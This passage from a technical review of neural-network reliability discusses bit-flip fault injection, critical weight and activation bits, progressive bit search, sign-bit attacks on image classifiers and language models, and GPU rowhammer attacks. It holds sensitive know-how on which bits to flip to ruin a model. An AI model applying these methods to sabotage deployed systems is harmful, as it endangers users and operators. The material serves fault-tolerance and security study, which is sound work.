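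A designer can use the results to learn which operators and bit positions tend to be dangerous. But every camera frame produces new activations, so the designer cannot take the two million bits found in ten frames and protect those same bits while the car is driving.

### What the comparison with random injection shows

Chen and colleagues also measured how many critical bits random injection finds. Even with as many runs as exhaustive injection, it found only about 63% of them. To explain this, they argue in the introduction that critical bits cluster together, so random sampling cannot find them. They also point out, when discussing the results, that random injection often picks the same bit more than once.

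The second explanation accounts for the whole shortfall. Suppose there are N bits and each run picks one at random, without excluding bits already tried. The probability that a given bit escapes all N runs is

(1 − 1/N)ᴺ ≈ 1/e ≈ 36.8%,

so the expected coverage is 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%. With a number of runs equal to a fraction f of N, the expected coverage is 1 − e^(−f). These formulas apply to any fixed set of bits, whether its members sit together or far apart, because every bit has the same chance of selection. Clustering therefore has no effect on the recall of random injection.

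The reported figures follow the formula closely.

| Random runs, as a share of all bits | Recall predicted by 1 − e^(−f) | Average recall over the eight tests | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 62.9–63.5% |
| 50% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 36.0–39.6% |
| 25% | 22.1% | 21.9% | 20.2–22.3% |
| about 20% | 18.1% | 17.7% | 15.6–19.0% |
| about 10% | 9.5% | 9.3% | 8.1–10.0% |
| about 5% | 4.9% | 4.7% | 4.2–5.2% |

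Random injection would not repeat bits if it kept a record of those already tried. It would then find about 20% of the critical bits with 20% of the runs, and all of them with 100%. The comparison that gives random injection as many runs as there are bits is therefore unfair to it, but the comparison at equal numbers of runs is fair. In every test, BinFI finds more than 98% of the critical bits with a number of runs that would let random injection find 20% at best.

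BinFI's binary search works because the critical bits cluster at the top of each list. A simpler method could exploit the same pattern. For example, an engineer could search a small sample of activations from each operator, find the typical boundary between critical and non-critical bits, and apply it to the rest. Chen and colleagues did not compare BinFI with such a shortcut, so it is unclear how much of its accuracy depends on searching every activation.

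Random injection is still better for estimating the fraction of bits that are critical, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The estimate's accuracy depends mainly on the number of runs rather than the number of bits in the network. For Dave at 5 degrees, random injection came within 0.12 percentage points of the true fraction with about 5% of the runs that exhaustive injection needs.

Newer methods need far fewer runs. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) groups activations by how much a flip in a given bit would change them, then samples most heavily from the groups that are common and hard to predict. For ResNet8, a small image classifier, it used 34,934 injections, compared with about 9.4 million for exhaustive injection, and stayed within its target error of one percentage point. It estimates failure rates for each layer and bit position but doesn't list the critical bits.

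### Non-monotonic functions

Chen and colleagues tried BinFI on two networks that contain a non-monotonic function. The first was a small network with the Swish activation function, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the input. As the input increases from large negative values, Swish's output falls from near zero to slightly below it, then rises. BinFI still reached a recall of 98.9% and a precision of 97.3% on this network.

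The second network was AlexNet with local response normalisation, the step that shrank very large activations in the 2017 accelerator study. BinFI's recall was 98.8%, but its precision fell to 76.4%, so nearly a quarter of the bits it marked as critical were harmless.

The normalisation formula shows how such false alarms arise. In the original AlexNet, the step divides an activation a by (2 + 0.0001 × s)^0.75, where s is the sum of the squares of a and its neighbours. If the neighbours are small, s is about a², and the result peaks when a is 200. An activation of 200 becomes about 52, whereas one of 1,048,576 becomes about 1. A flip that adds about 200 can therefore do more harm than one that adds a million. When BinFI finds that the smaller flip causes a failure, it marks the larger one as critical without testing it.

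The search should work in floating point too, although Chen and colleagues report results only for fixed point. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), a study of faults during language model training, flipping exponent bit j of a BF16 number multiplies the number by 2^(2ʲ) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same amount if the bit was 1. Here j counts from zero at the lowest exponent bit. A higher position therefore means a larger increase among the 0-bits and a larger decrease among the 1-bits, so both lists stay in order except where a flip produces infinity or NaN.

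A fixed list of dangerous bit positions does not carry over. When Bires and colleagues flipped the same FP32 exponent bit in many activations of one ResNet8 layer, accuracy dropped sharply for some ranges of the original value and hardly at all for others. BinFI can handle this because it reads each value before searching.

### Does the rule hold for transformers?

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, differ from the image networks of 2019 in ways that matter for BinFI. Many use the Swish activation function, usually called SiLU, on which BinFI still worked well. Their normalisation layers calculate new statistics for each input, so one large error can distort all the other values. Batch normalisation in a trained network uses fixed constants instead.

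Many transformers also multiply activations by one another. If both factors depend on the same corrupted value, the error in the product contains a squared term as well as a linear one. For example, if an error of x changes the product by x² − 4x, an error of 2 changes it by −4, but an error of 4 has no effect. Such reversals, where a larger error has a smaller effect, were expected to be harmless in image networks mainly because they would be confined to small errors. That need not be true in transformers.

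Studies from 2025 and 2026 provide only indirect evidence. *Not All Errors Are Equal*, which shares an author with BinFI, flipped chosen bit positions in the FP16 activations of Microsoft's language model Phi-3.5-mini. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 62.8% after flips of the top exponent bit and above 80% after flips in any other position. This fits the idea that high-order bits do the most harm, but the figures are averages over many activations, and BinFI requires higher-order bits to do more harm within each activation.

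BinFI assumes that only one bit flips and that a larger error does at least as much harm as a smaller one. Xie and colleagues describe some parts of a language model as having "non-monotonic" resilience, but that result is about combinations of errors, so it doesn't contradict BinFI. Their experiment held the total size of the errors constant and varied the number of errors. A few large errors or many tiny ones did little harm, while a moderate number of medium-sized ones did a lot. They also found that the damage stopped increasing beyond a certain bit position, because the model converts the results back to 8-bit integers. This is compatible with BinFI's rule, which allows a larger error to do the same harm as a smaller one.

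Faults during training are another reason for caution. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), the runs that ended with worse language models also had relatively large weight changes, but larger changes did not always mean a worse model. The faults differed in location as well as size, so these runs don't test the rule for a single activation either.

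A direct test could cover only part of a model. An FP16 activation has 16 bits, so flipping each bit separately in 2,000 activations would take 32,000 runs for one prompt, about a seventh of the number of runs BinFI used on AlexNet.

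## Flipping every weight bit in an image classifier

Critical weight bits stay in one place while the model is loaded, unlike the activation bits that BinFI finds, so a designer can protect those exact bits and an attacker can target them. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) looked for critical weight bits in 19 image classifiers by flipping one bit at a time. In most of these networks, almost half of the weights contained a bit that did serious damage when flipped alone, but such bits made up less than 2% of all the weight bits.

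The result was surprising because neural networks usually tolerate damage well. Engineers often delete a large share of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million weights reduced accuracy by no more than 5%.

### What the team flipped and what counted as damage

All 19 networks stored their weights in FP32. After each flip, the team measured the relative accuracy drop,

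RAD = (original accuracy − accuracy after the flip) ÷ original accuracy.

A bit was critical if flipping it gave a RAD above 0.1, and a weight was vulnerable if it contained at least one critical bit. The smallest network started at 95.71% accuracy, so a bit there was critical if flipping it pushed accuracy below about 86.1%. Hong (2020), in *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks*, explains that the team chose 10% because earlier attacks had struggled to do that much harm, so the threshold does not come from a safety requirement.

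Eight of the networks read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images. They have between 21,840 and 85,670 weights, counting biases and other learned numbers. The team flipped each of the 32 bits of every weight in these eight networks, one at a time, and ran each damaged network on 10,000 images. The smallest network required 698,880 damaged versions and about seven billion classifications.

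That method is too slow for large networks. The team estimated that VGG16, with 138 million weights, would take 942 days on their computers, so they took shortcuts:

- For six networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they flipped only exponent bits and used a tenth of the test images.
- For five networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they flipped only the top exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen weights. They repeated this with five different samples, again using a tenth of the images.

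Sampling 20,000 weights introduces little error. If the true share is near 42%, the standard error is about 0.35 percentage points. Testing only one bit in 32 matters more, because it makes the ImageNet figures lower bounds.

### Half of the weights, but 1–3% of the bits

In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable, and in the remaining network 99% were.

The base MNIST network has 21,840 weights of 32 bits each, or 698,880 bits. Hong and colleagues found that 11,019 of these bits, or 1.6%, cause damage when flipped. These critical bits are spread across 10,972 weights, about half of the network's weights, so nearly every vulnerable weight has exactly one critical bit.

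The same calculation works for the other networks for which the team counted damaging flips.

| Network | Weights | Vulnerable weights | Damaging flips | Share of all bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 21,840 | 50.2% | 11,019 | 1.58% |
| MNIST, base with PReLU | 21,843 | 99.2% | 21,711 | 3.11% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 61,706 | 46.8% | 28,902 | 1.46% |
| CIFAR10, base with dropout | 776,394 | 40.5% | 314,768 | 1.27% |
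| CIFAR10, AlexNet | 2,506,570 | 47.3% | 1,185,964 | 1.48% |

These counts cover the sign bit and the eight exponent bits. Mantissa bits rarely did significant damage in the MNIST networks, so including them would add little. Hong and colleagues label the fourth row as the CIFAR10 base network without dropout, but that network has 363,630 vulnerable weights, more than the number of damaging flips in the row. This is impossible, because each vulnerable weight has at least one damaging flip. The count fits the dropout version, which has 314,745 vulnerable weights.

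If only the top exponent bit of each vulnerable weight is critical, then between 1.3% and 1.5% of all weight bits in the ImageNet networks are critical, which is the share of vulnerable weights divided by 32.

An attacker who can choose the bit position but not the weight would damage the base MNIST network about half the time, while a particle strike that flips a random weight bit would damage it about one time in 63.

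The lower figure is still hard to reconcile with the experiment that corrupted 2,600 weights. At a rate of 1.3%, 2,600 random bit flips in FP32 weights would include more than 30 damaging ones. The earlier experiment probably used a different number format or a different kind of error.

### Only flips from 0 to 1 did damage

Every damaging flip in the five networks in the table changed a 0 to a 1, and nearly all were in the top exponent bit. Such a flip typically multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. The weight then dominates every sum that includes it, and the resulting activation outweighs the others in later layers.

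The next three exponent bits rarely matter because they are already 1 in any weight with a magnitude between about 0.00003 and 2, so flipping one can only shrink the weight. A flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent changes a typical weight by less than 1, and these networks tolerated changes of that size.

*Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) found part of the same pattern in another FP32 network, which detects anomalies in satellite data. Mantissa flips did no harm and exponent flips did the most harm, but the damage peaked at one of the lower exponent bits. Flips from 0 to 1 were only slightly worse than flips from 1 to 0.

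Hong and colleagues also concluded that sign flips cannot do severe damage, because they change a typical weight by at most 2. That held for the MNIST networks, where they tested every sign bit, but the shortcuts they used on the larger networks left out the sign bits. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, found critical sign bits by looking for large weights in a network's early layers. A single sign flip removed 93.9% of the accuracy of ShuffleNetV2, an image classifier.

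Sign bits whose flips cause severe damage seem to be rare. In many of the 48 ImageNet networks that Galil and colleagues tested, even 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. Counting these bits would therefore barely change the critical fraction that Hong and colleagues measured, but protecting only exponent bits would leave some very damaging flips possible.

### ReLU hides about half of the damage

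Only half of the weights are vulnerable to a flip of the top exponent bit, mainly because ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

In most layers, the incoming activations have passed through a ReLU, so none of them is negative. A flip that enlarges a positive weight therefore makes the neuron's sum hugely positive, and ReLU passes it on. If the weight is negative, the sum becomes hugely negative and ReLU turns it into zero. The network can usually do without one neuron's output, so the negative weights, roughly half of the total, are protected.

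Hong and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing ReLU with PReLU, which multiplies negative values by a learned number instead of setting them to zero. With PReLU, a value near −10³⁷ stays enormous. The share of vulnerable weights in the base MNIST network rose from 50.2% to 99.2%, and the share of critical bits roughly doubled to 3.1%.

Negative weights were also vulnerable in the first and last layers of LeNet-5, which uses ReLU. For the first layer, the team suggest that corrupting a weight has much the same effect as corrupting the image. The last layer has no ReLU, so a hugely negative score remains and stops the network from choosing one of the ten digits. That would reduce accuracy by about a tenth, which is the study's threshold. In a network with 1,000 classes, losing one class would reduce accuracy by only about 0.1%, so the same kind of flip would fall below the threshold.

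### Width, dropout and batch normalisation made little difference

Widening the networks barely changed the share of weights that were vulnerable. Doubling the width of the base MNIST network raised the number of weights from 21,840 to 85,670, while the vulnerable share went from 50.2% to 50.0%. For CIFAR10, the share was 46.7% in a slim network and 46.8% in one twice as wide. Having more neurons in each layer doesn't offset a single bad weight, because a value multiplied by 2¹²⁸ is large enough to overwhelm a sum of any realistic length.

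Dropout switches off random neurons during training so that the network does not rely too much on any one of them. Like batch normalisation, it tends to make the weights smaller. The largest effect came from dropout in the CIFAR10 base network, where the vulnerable share fell from 46.8% to 40.5%. With both dropout and batch normalisation, the share was 46.0%. Even a somewhat smaller weight still becomes a very large number after the flip.

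Batch normalisation parameters vary in sensitivity. Hong and colleagues found that corrupting the stored means and variances did negligible harm. However, *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024), a study of networks that label every pixel of an image, found that the scale factor in these layers was the most sensitive parameter of all. Each scale factor multiplies a whole channel of activations.

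Network design also mattered little. InceptionV3 had the lowest share among the ImageNet networks, 40.8%, but only because it contains extra classifiers that are ignored after training. Without them, its share was 46.5%.

Critical bits can survive retraining. Developers often take a public network, keep its early layers unchanged and train the rest for a new task. The team did this with VGG16 for traffic signs and with ResNet50 for flowers. Every vulnerable weight they had found in the unchanged layers of the original network was also vulnerable in the new one, as were more than half of those in the retrained layers. Someone who has found the critical bits of a popular public network therefore also knows many of the critical bits in products built from it.

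### What the 10% threshold misses

When the threshold was raised, about 40% of the weights in LeNet-5 still had a bit whose flip removed more than half of the accuracy. In ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3, the share of vulnerable weights was almost the same at a threshold of 80% as at 10%, so a flip that damaged these networks usually removed most of their accuracy.

The threshold misses errors that affect only a few images. Hong and colleagues looked for flips that changed one chosen image's label to a specific wrong one while lowering overall accuracy by less than 5%. In the base MNIST network, 209 weights had a bit that, when flipped, made the network label one particular 6 as a 0. In the CIFAR10 version of AlexNet, about 8,000 weights had a bit whose flip made it label a particular frog as a cat. In a network that reads road signs, such a mistake could matter more than a general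 loss of accuracy, but the 40–99% figures would not include it.

### Huge values are easy to catch

The figures are for networks that run without checks on their values. Few trained weights have a 1 in the top exponent bit, so a simple memory scan for such weights could find most of the damaging flips. A program can also stop when an output is infinite or NaN, but in the study these outputs counted as ordinary wrong answers.

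Even a crude limit on activations greatly reduced the share of vulnerable weights. When the team capped each layer of the ImageNet version of AlexNet at the largest activation seen in normal use, that share fell from 47.3% to 5.3% with no loss of accuracy. In VGG16, it fell from 41.1% to 12.1%. Capping every layer at 6 lowered AlexNet's share further, to 2.8%, but reduced its normal accuracy from 56.5% to 39.8%. Because the team trained the base MNIST network with this cap from the start, only 1.4% of its weights were vulnerable and its accuracy did not suffer.

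Storing weights as 8-bit integers prevents huge values. In a quantised LeNet-5, the team found no vulnerable weights among 62,600. This result does not extend to every quantised network, since Galil and colleagues removed 99.4% of an INT8 ResNet-50's accuracy with one sign flip. Range checks also miss sign flips, because they leave the size of the weight unchanged.

### Damaging flips in real GPU memory

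Hong and colleagues also simulated an attack on VGG16 by someone who doesn't know where a bit flip will land. The simulation used records of real bit flips from 12 memory setups, with 25 runs for each. Accuracy fell by more than 10% in an average of 15.6 runs per setup, ranging from one run for the least fragile memory to 24 for the most fragile. Only 6 of the 300 runs crashed the program.

These success rates are much higher than 1.3% because a run could include many flips. If each random flip has a 1.3% chance of doing damage, about 52 flips give an even chance of at least one that does damage.

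The GPUHammer attack did the same kind of damage on a real A6000 graphics card with ECC switched off. Lin and colleagues attacked the same five ImageNet architectures, this time with FP16 weights. They used four of the bit flips they had produced, all from 0 to 1. Two hit the top exponent bit of a weight and two hit mantissa bits. They tried each flip 50 times per network, placing a different weight in the affected position each time, and reported the worst result.

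The exponent flips reduced average accuracy from 71.3% to less than 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The mantissa flips left it at 71.2%. With one of the exponent flips, the largest share of accuracy lost in any single attempt averaged 20% after two attempts and more than 99% after eight.

If the vulnerable share were close to half, the first two attempts would probably have caused a larger loss. The share may be lower in FP16, where flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by only 65,536, but five networks are too few to be sure.

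The attack had little effect on FP32 models because none of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight. Lin and colleagues expected a longer search to find a flip in that bit.

ECC would have corrected all of these flips. On the A6000, it slowed machine learning programs by 3 to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. Systems with such cards usually leave it off by default.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the later attack that gets past ECC. The team tested four NVIDIA workstation cards with ECC off and produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with about 16 for GPUHammer. Their flips included 387 pairs that ECC could detect but not repair, and two groups of three that it could miss.

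With ECC on, an A6000 had about one unrepairable error an hour. Each one stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. The team recorded 94 such errors and one silent error, so a model on a card with ECC is much more likely to crash than to give a wrong answer. GPUThor demonstrated crashes and a takeover of the host computer with ECC on. The measured accuracy losses come from GPUHammer, with ECC off.

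GPUHammer caused no flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre card with high-bandwidth memory. GPUThor caused none on the tested cards that had high-bandwidth memory or newer types of graphics memory. These results are only weak evidence of immunity, because the number of flips found on the A6000 rose from 16 per gigabyte to about 114,000 per gigabyte between the two studies.

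## Searching for small sets of weight bits that do damage together

Nearly all the damage that Hong and colleagues measured came from flips that gave a weight a huge value. A single flip can't do this to an INT8 weight, because it has no exponent. An attacker can still ruin a quantised network, but usually needs several flips in the right places. Researchers have found fast ways to search for these sets of flips, and they often use the size of the set to measure how fragile a network is.

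### How far an INT8 flip can move a weight

Flipping one bit of an INT8 weight changes it by at most 128 steps. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) sets the step size to the largest weight in the layer divided by 127, so a single flip can change a weight by at most about the size of that largest weight.

Flipping the top bit of an INT8 weight stored as 2 changes it to −126, one of the most negative values the layer can hold. For a small weight, this can be far worse than a floating-point sign flip, which only changes 0.02 to −0.02.

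Few INT8 weight bits do serious harm alone. In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei flipped every bit in the file of a small INT8 digit-recognition model, one at a time, and ran each damaged version on a commercial accelerator. Only about 15 of the 4,544 bits that held weights and biases (0.33%) cut accuracy by more than a fifth when flipped. The harmful bits they describe are the top two bits of the last layer's biases, where a flip shifts one digit's score for every image.

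The scales are much more fragile. Gongye and Fei flipped the top bit of one layer's scale at a time in two larger networks. More than half of the flips in ResNet-18 and 35% of those in ResNet-50 reduced the network to guessing among 1,000 classes. These scales were also 8-bit integers, so the damage did not come from flipping an exponent bit. In one example the flip changed a scale from 134 to 6, which pushed most of the layer's outputs to the ends of the INT8 range.

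### Progressive bit search

Rakin and colleagues looked for the smallest set of weight bits that, when flipped, would make a quantised network no more accurate than random guessing. Trying every set is impossible, so their method, progressive bit search, adds one flip at a time. It uses the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from what they were before any flip. The attacker needs the weights and a small sample of images, but not the correct labels.

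The gradient of the loss estimates how fast the loss would change if a value changed slightly. For bit i of a weight w, counting from zero at the lowest bit,

∂L/∂bᵢ = ∂L/∂w × 2ⁱ × Δw,

where Δw is the size of one step. The top bit has −128 in place of 2ⁱ. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Run the network on the sample and calculate the gradient for every weight bit.
2. In each layer, pick the bit with the largest gradient in absolute value. If flipping it should raise the loss, flip it, measure the loss and flip it back.
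3. Compare the layers and permanently flip the bit that raised the loss most.
4. Start again with the damaged network, until its accuracy is no better than guessing.

The second step is necessary because the gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes, and flipping a bit can change a weight by 128 steps. ResNet-18 has about 20 layers with weights, so 13 rounds take fewer than 300 measurements of the loss, compared with 93.5 million to test every bit individually.

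| Network (INT8, ImageNet) | Weight bits | Accuracy before | Flips needed to push accuracy below 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 488,806,720 | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 93,516,096 | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174,381,376 | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204,456,256 | 75.8% | 11 |

Each count is the median of five trials. For comparison, flipping 100 random bits in the quantised ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the floating-point version, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to break the network.

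### What the 13 flips measure

The result for ResNet-18 shows that k, the size of the smallest set of bits that makes the network fail when flipped, is at most 13. The true value could be lower, because the search picks the best next flip at each step and never revisits earlier choices.

The counts also vary between trials, although only the sample of images changes. For an INT8 ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR10, the five trials took 6, 10, 11, 13 and 22 flips. The lowest count gives the tightest upper limit on k, so k is at most 6 for that network, even though the median count is 11. In a 4-bit version of the same network, one trial took 50 flips.

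A network with no critical bits can still fail after two bit flips. Suppose a classifier has two INT8 weights, both stored as 80 with a scale of 0.01, and both inputs are 1. It reports a stop sign if the weighted sum is above zero.

| Top bits flipped | First weight | Second weight | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | stop sign |
| First weight only | −0.48 | 0.80 | 0.32 | stop sign |
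| Second weight only | 0.80 | −0.48 | 0.32 | stop sign |
| Both | −0.48 | −0.48 | −0.96 | no stop sign |

A top-bit flip lowers the sum more than any other single flip, but not by enough to hide the stop sign, so none of the 16 bits is critical and the critical fraction is zero. Two flips together can hide it, so k is 2. Five of the 120 possible pairs do so, and they involve four different bits. A search that stopped at the first damaging pair would not find either of these counts.

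The example also shows why the search tracks the loss instead of the accuracy. The first flip changes no answers, but it cuts the margin from 1.60 to 0.32. The loss rises, so the search keeps the flip.

A gradient-guided search can miss some pairs of bits. Suppose a neuron's sum is −1 and each of two flips would raise it by 0.64. ReLU outputs zero after either flip alone and 0.28 after both. While the sum is negative, the gradient is zero, so the search passes over both bits. *AttentionBreaker* (Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) applies an evolutionary search to language models. Such a search can in principle find these pairs because it alters whole sets of bits and keeps the most damaging sets.

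The random test also gives little information about the number of critical bits. If 3% of the bits in ResNet-18 were critical, a run of 100 random flips would miss them all about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). One harmless run is therefore decent evidence that fewer than about 3% of the bits are critical, but there could still be up to 2.8 million of them.

The 13 bits hardly matter as a set for random faults. There are about 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 13 bits from 93.5 million, so particle strikes will almost certainly never hit that combination. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip might hit it, but would have to flip all 13 correctly.

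### Flips that add up and flips that cancel

Damage from bit flips also builds up in real networks, as it does in the toy example. Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024), in *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*, attacked two FP32 networks that read digits: a small one with 50,000 weights and a much larger VGG network. One experiment allowed only flips that kept each weight within the network's original range, which limits the damage from one flip much as INT8 does.

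One flip chosen this way had no measurable effect on either network. Fifteen flips removed about a fifth of the accuracy, and 70 removed 84% in the VGG network and 86% in the small one. A loss of about 90% would reduce a network to guessing among ten digits. The method may have missed more damaging single flips, so the experiment does not rule out a critical bit within the normal range.

Levy and colleagues found that the VGG network lost 8% of its accuracy when they chose all 70 flips from one gradient, but 84% when they chose seven at a time over ten rounds, recalculating the gradient each round. Each flip changes which other bits are dangerous, so ranking bits on the intact network poorly predicts the damage they will do together.

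Flips can also partly offset one another. In the small network, Levy and colleagues tested the top exponent bit of every weight and then flipped the worst ones together. Flipping the 35 worst bits removed 97% of the accuracy, but flipping the 140 worst removed only 89%. They attribute the smaller loss to flips with conflicting effects. Still, the network was only about as accurate as guessing after 140 flips, compared with worse than guessing after 35.

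Galil and colleagues found clearer cases inside single kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolution slides across an image. In MobileNetV3-Large, two sign flips removed 81.3% of the accuracy. A third flip in the same kernel as one of the first two reduced the accuracy loss to 47.0%, while one in a different kernel raised it to 94.0%.

Flipping the signs of weights wᵢ and wⱼ changes the kernel's output by −2(wᵢxᵢ + wⱼxⱼ), where xᵢ and xⱼ are the pixels they multiply. A kernel that detects edges has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the two terms tend to have opposite signs and partly cancel.

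### Choosing sign bits without data

Progressive bit search needs sample images and repeated runs of the network, but the basic rule that Galil and colleagues propose needs neither. It uses only the first ten layers, sorting their weights by size and flipping the signs of the largest, with at most one flip per kernel.

They justify the preference for large weights with a standard approximation. Training leaves the gradient of the loss close to zero, so the effect of a change depends mainly on the curvature H, which describes how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from its trained value. A sign flip moves a weight θ by −2θ, which gives

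ΔL ≈ ½ × H × (2θ)² = 2Hθ².

If H is similar across a layer, flipping the largest weights does the most damage. The approximation is rough for such big changes, and it does not explain why early layers should matter more, though experiments suggest that they do. Flipping the largest weight in the first ten layers of ShuffleNetV2 was enough to ruin it. Flipping the sign of the largest weight in the whole network removed only 0.13% of the accuracy, because its largest weights are in late layers.

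Rakin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a quantised VGG16 trained on CIFAR10. Twenty flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10.1%, the level of random guessing, while 20 in the last layer left it at 84.6%. The 2017 accelerator study found the last layers of three networks more vulnerable, but it flipped bits in activations, not weights. A corrupted activation in the first layer is one number among many thousands, whereas a corrupted weight there distorts a whole map of activations in every image.

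A second version of the rule makes one forward and one backward pass on random noise to obtain a gradient g for each weight. It ranks the weights by

|θ| + |θg + ½θ²g²|,

so a moderately large weight with a strong influence on the output can outrank a larger one.

This second version produced the best-known result, a 99.8% loss of accuracy in ResNet-50 from two sign flips. The first flip alone removed 99.4%, so nearly all the damage came from one critical bit rather than from two bits that are harmful only together. With the basic rule, two flips removed 6.6% and ten removed 51.9%, although another comparison in the paper gives 99.7% after eight.

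One flip is far fewer than the 11 that Rakin and colleagues needed for ResNet-50. The two teams attacked differently trained copies, with accuracies of 80.4% and 75.8%, so part of the gap may come from the weights. But when Galil and colleagues ran progressive bit search in their own comparison on ResNet-50, it needed five flips to remove 99.7% of the accuracy, because it missed a critical bit that they had found with a method that requires less computation.

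With each version, ten flips removed more than 60% of the accuracy in 42 of 48 ImageNet networks, according to the paper's list of results (43 according to its text). The exceptions differ between the versions. ResNet-152 lost 32% under both, but a small EfficientNetV2 lost 91% under the basic rule and only 13% with the extra pass.

In some floating-point networks, flipping exponent bits does more damage than flipping sign bits. Ten sign flips removed 71% of ResNet-18's accuracy, while ten flips of the top exponent bit removed 99.9%. In EfficientNet-B0, sign flips did more damage, removing 96% of accuracy compared with 37% for exponent flips.

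### Why one language model fails after two flips and another survives 30

Almalky, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable are Large Language Models (LLMs) against Adversarial Bit-Flip Attacks?*, applied progressive bit search, previously used on image classifiers, to language models. Flipping chosen bits can ruin these models too. One flip is enough for some models, but the number needed varies enormously.

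Galil and colleagues flipped sign bits in three language models and tested each model on the same 50 mathematics problems. The table shows the models' accuracy after the flips. A block is a group of layers that a language model repeats many times. "Largest weights" means the basic rule without the limit of one flip per kernel.

| Model, and where the flips could fall | Accuracy before | Largest weights | With one extra pass | Random flips |
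|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, first five blocks | 78% | 0% after 2 | 0% after 4 | 70% after 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, first five blocks | 86% | 84% after 30 | 4% after 28 | 80% after 100 |
| Qwen3-4B, all blocks | 86% | 0% after 14 | 4% after 4 | not reported |
| Nemotron Nano 8B, first five blocks | 94% | 0% after 32 | 0% after 17 | 92% after 100 |

The selection rule explains much of the variation. Flipping the 30 largest weights in the first five blocks of Qwen3-4B lowered its score by one problem out of 50. When the same rule could choose from the whole model, 14 flips left it unable to solve any of the same 50 problems.

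No rule was best for every model. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the basic rule needed seven flips instead of two when it could choose from all blocks. The version with the extra pass did not remove 90% of that model's accuracy even with 100 flips, so a model that withstands 100 carefully chosen flips may still fail after two different ones.

In *Ghosting Your LLM*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the choice of bits matters, using an INT8 version of Llama-2-7B. Up to 100 random flips did not noticeably raise the model's perplexity, and neither did random flips within the layer that their method had marked as most sensitive. The method then scored each weight in that layer by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input activations, and tested flips of the top bit in the highest-scoring weights. The first flip it selected raised perplexity from 12 to about 1,500.

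Random flips do sometimes cause damage, however. In the *Rotated Robustness* experiment on OPT-125M, the worst trial reached a perplexity of 6,442, but each trial involved roughly 200,000 flips, and most trials left the model close to normal.

The number of flips needed to break a model also depends on its architecture or training. With the same rule and the same five blocks, Qwen3-30B-A3B failed after two flips and Nemotron Nano after 32. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. The two flips hit two different experts, and most text bypasses both, but Galil and colleagues suggest that the corrupted values spread to later text through attention, the step in which a language model combines information from different positions.

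The largest of these three models was the easiest to break with well-chosen flips, so size alone does not protect a model. Size seems to help more when there are thousands of flips. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 0.048 after 5,000 flips, one with 7 billion scored 0.153, and one with 70 billion scored 0.584. The 7-billion-weight model scored 0.407 after 500 flips. The comparison favours the largest model, because 5,000 flips amount to one for every 14 million of its weights, compared with one for every 300,000 in the smallest.

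How bad the damage looks also depends on the task used to measure it, though less than on which bits are flipped. *Ghosting Your LLM* flipped six bits in an INT8 version of Qwen3-8B and tested the damaged model on several multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 72.7% to 26.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, fell from 82.9% to 38.2%, which is still noticeably better than guessing.

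A long answer may also be easier to ruin than a short one. A model solving a mathematics problem writes many words, each of which depends on the earlier ones, so a small error can grow. Galil and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why random sign flips hurt language models more than image classifiers. Errors have less chance to build up in a sentiment test, where the model only has to classify a film review as positive or negative.

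Even so, such a test offers little protection. Galil and colleagues trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to judge film reviews, then flipped some of its sign bits. Its accuracy fell from 93.2% to an average of about 16% over attacks of one to ten flips. Guessing would give about 50%, so the flips probably reversed many of its answers instead of making them random.

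## From a wrong output to a driving hazard

The experiments so far check a network's output for a wrong label, lower accuracy or, in BinFI's tests, a steering angle that is off by more than a set number of degrees. One wrong output may do no harm on the road, because the car computes new commands many times a second and can correct itself. But a much smaller error can cause a collision if another car has just cut in. To tell these cases apart, researchers use closed-loop testing, in which the driving software runs in a simulator where each command moves the car and so changes the next camera image.

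### STAFI: which bits to flip, and when

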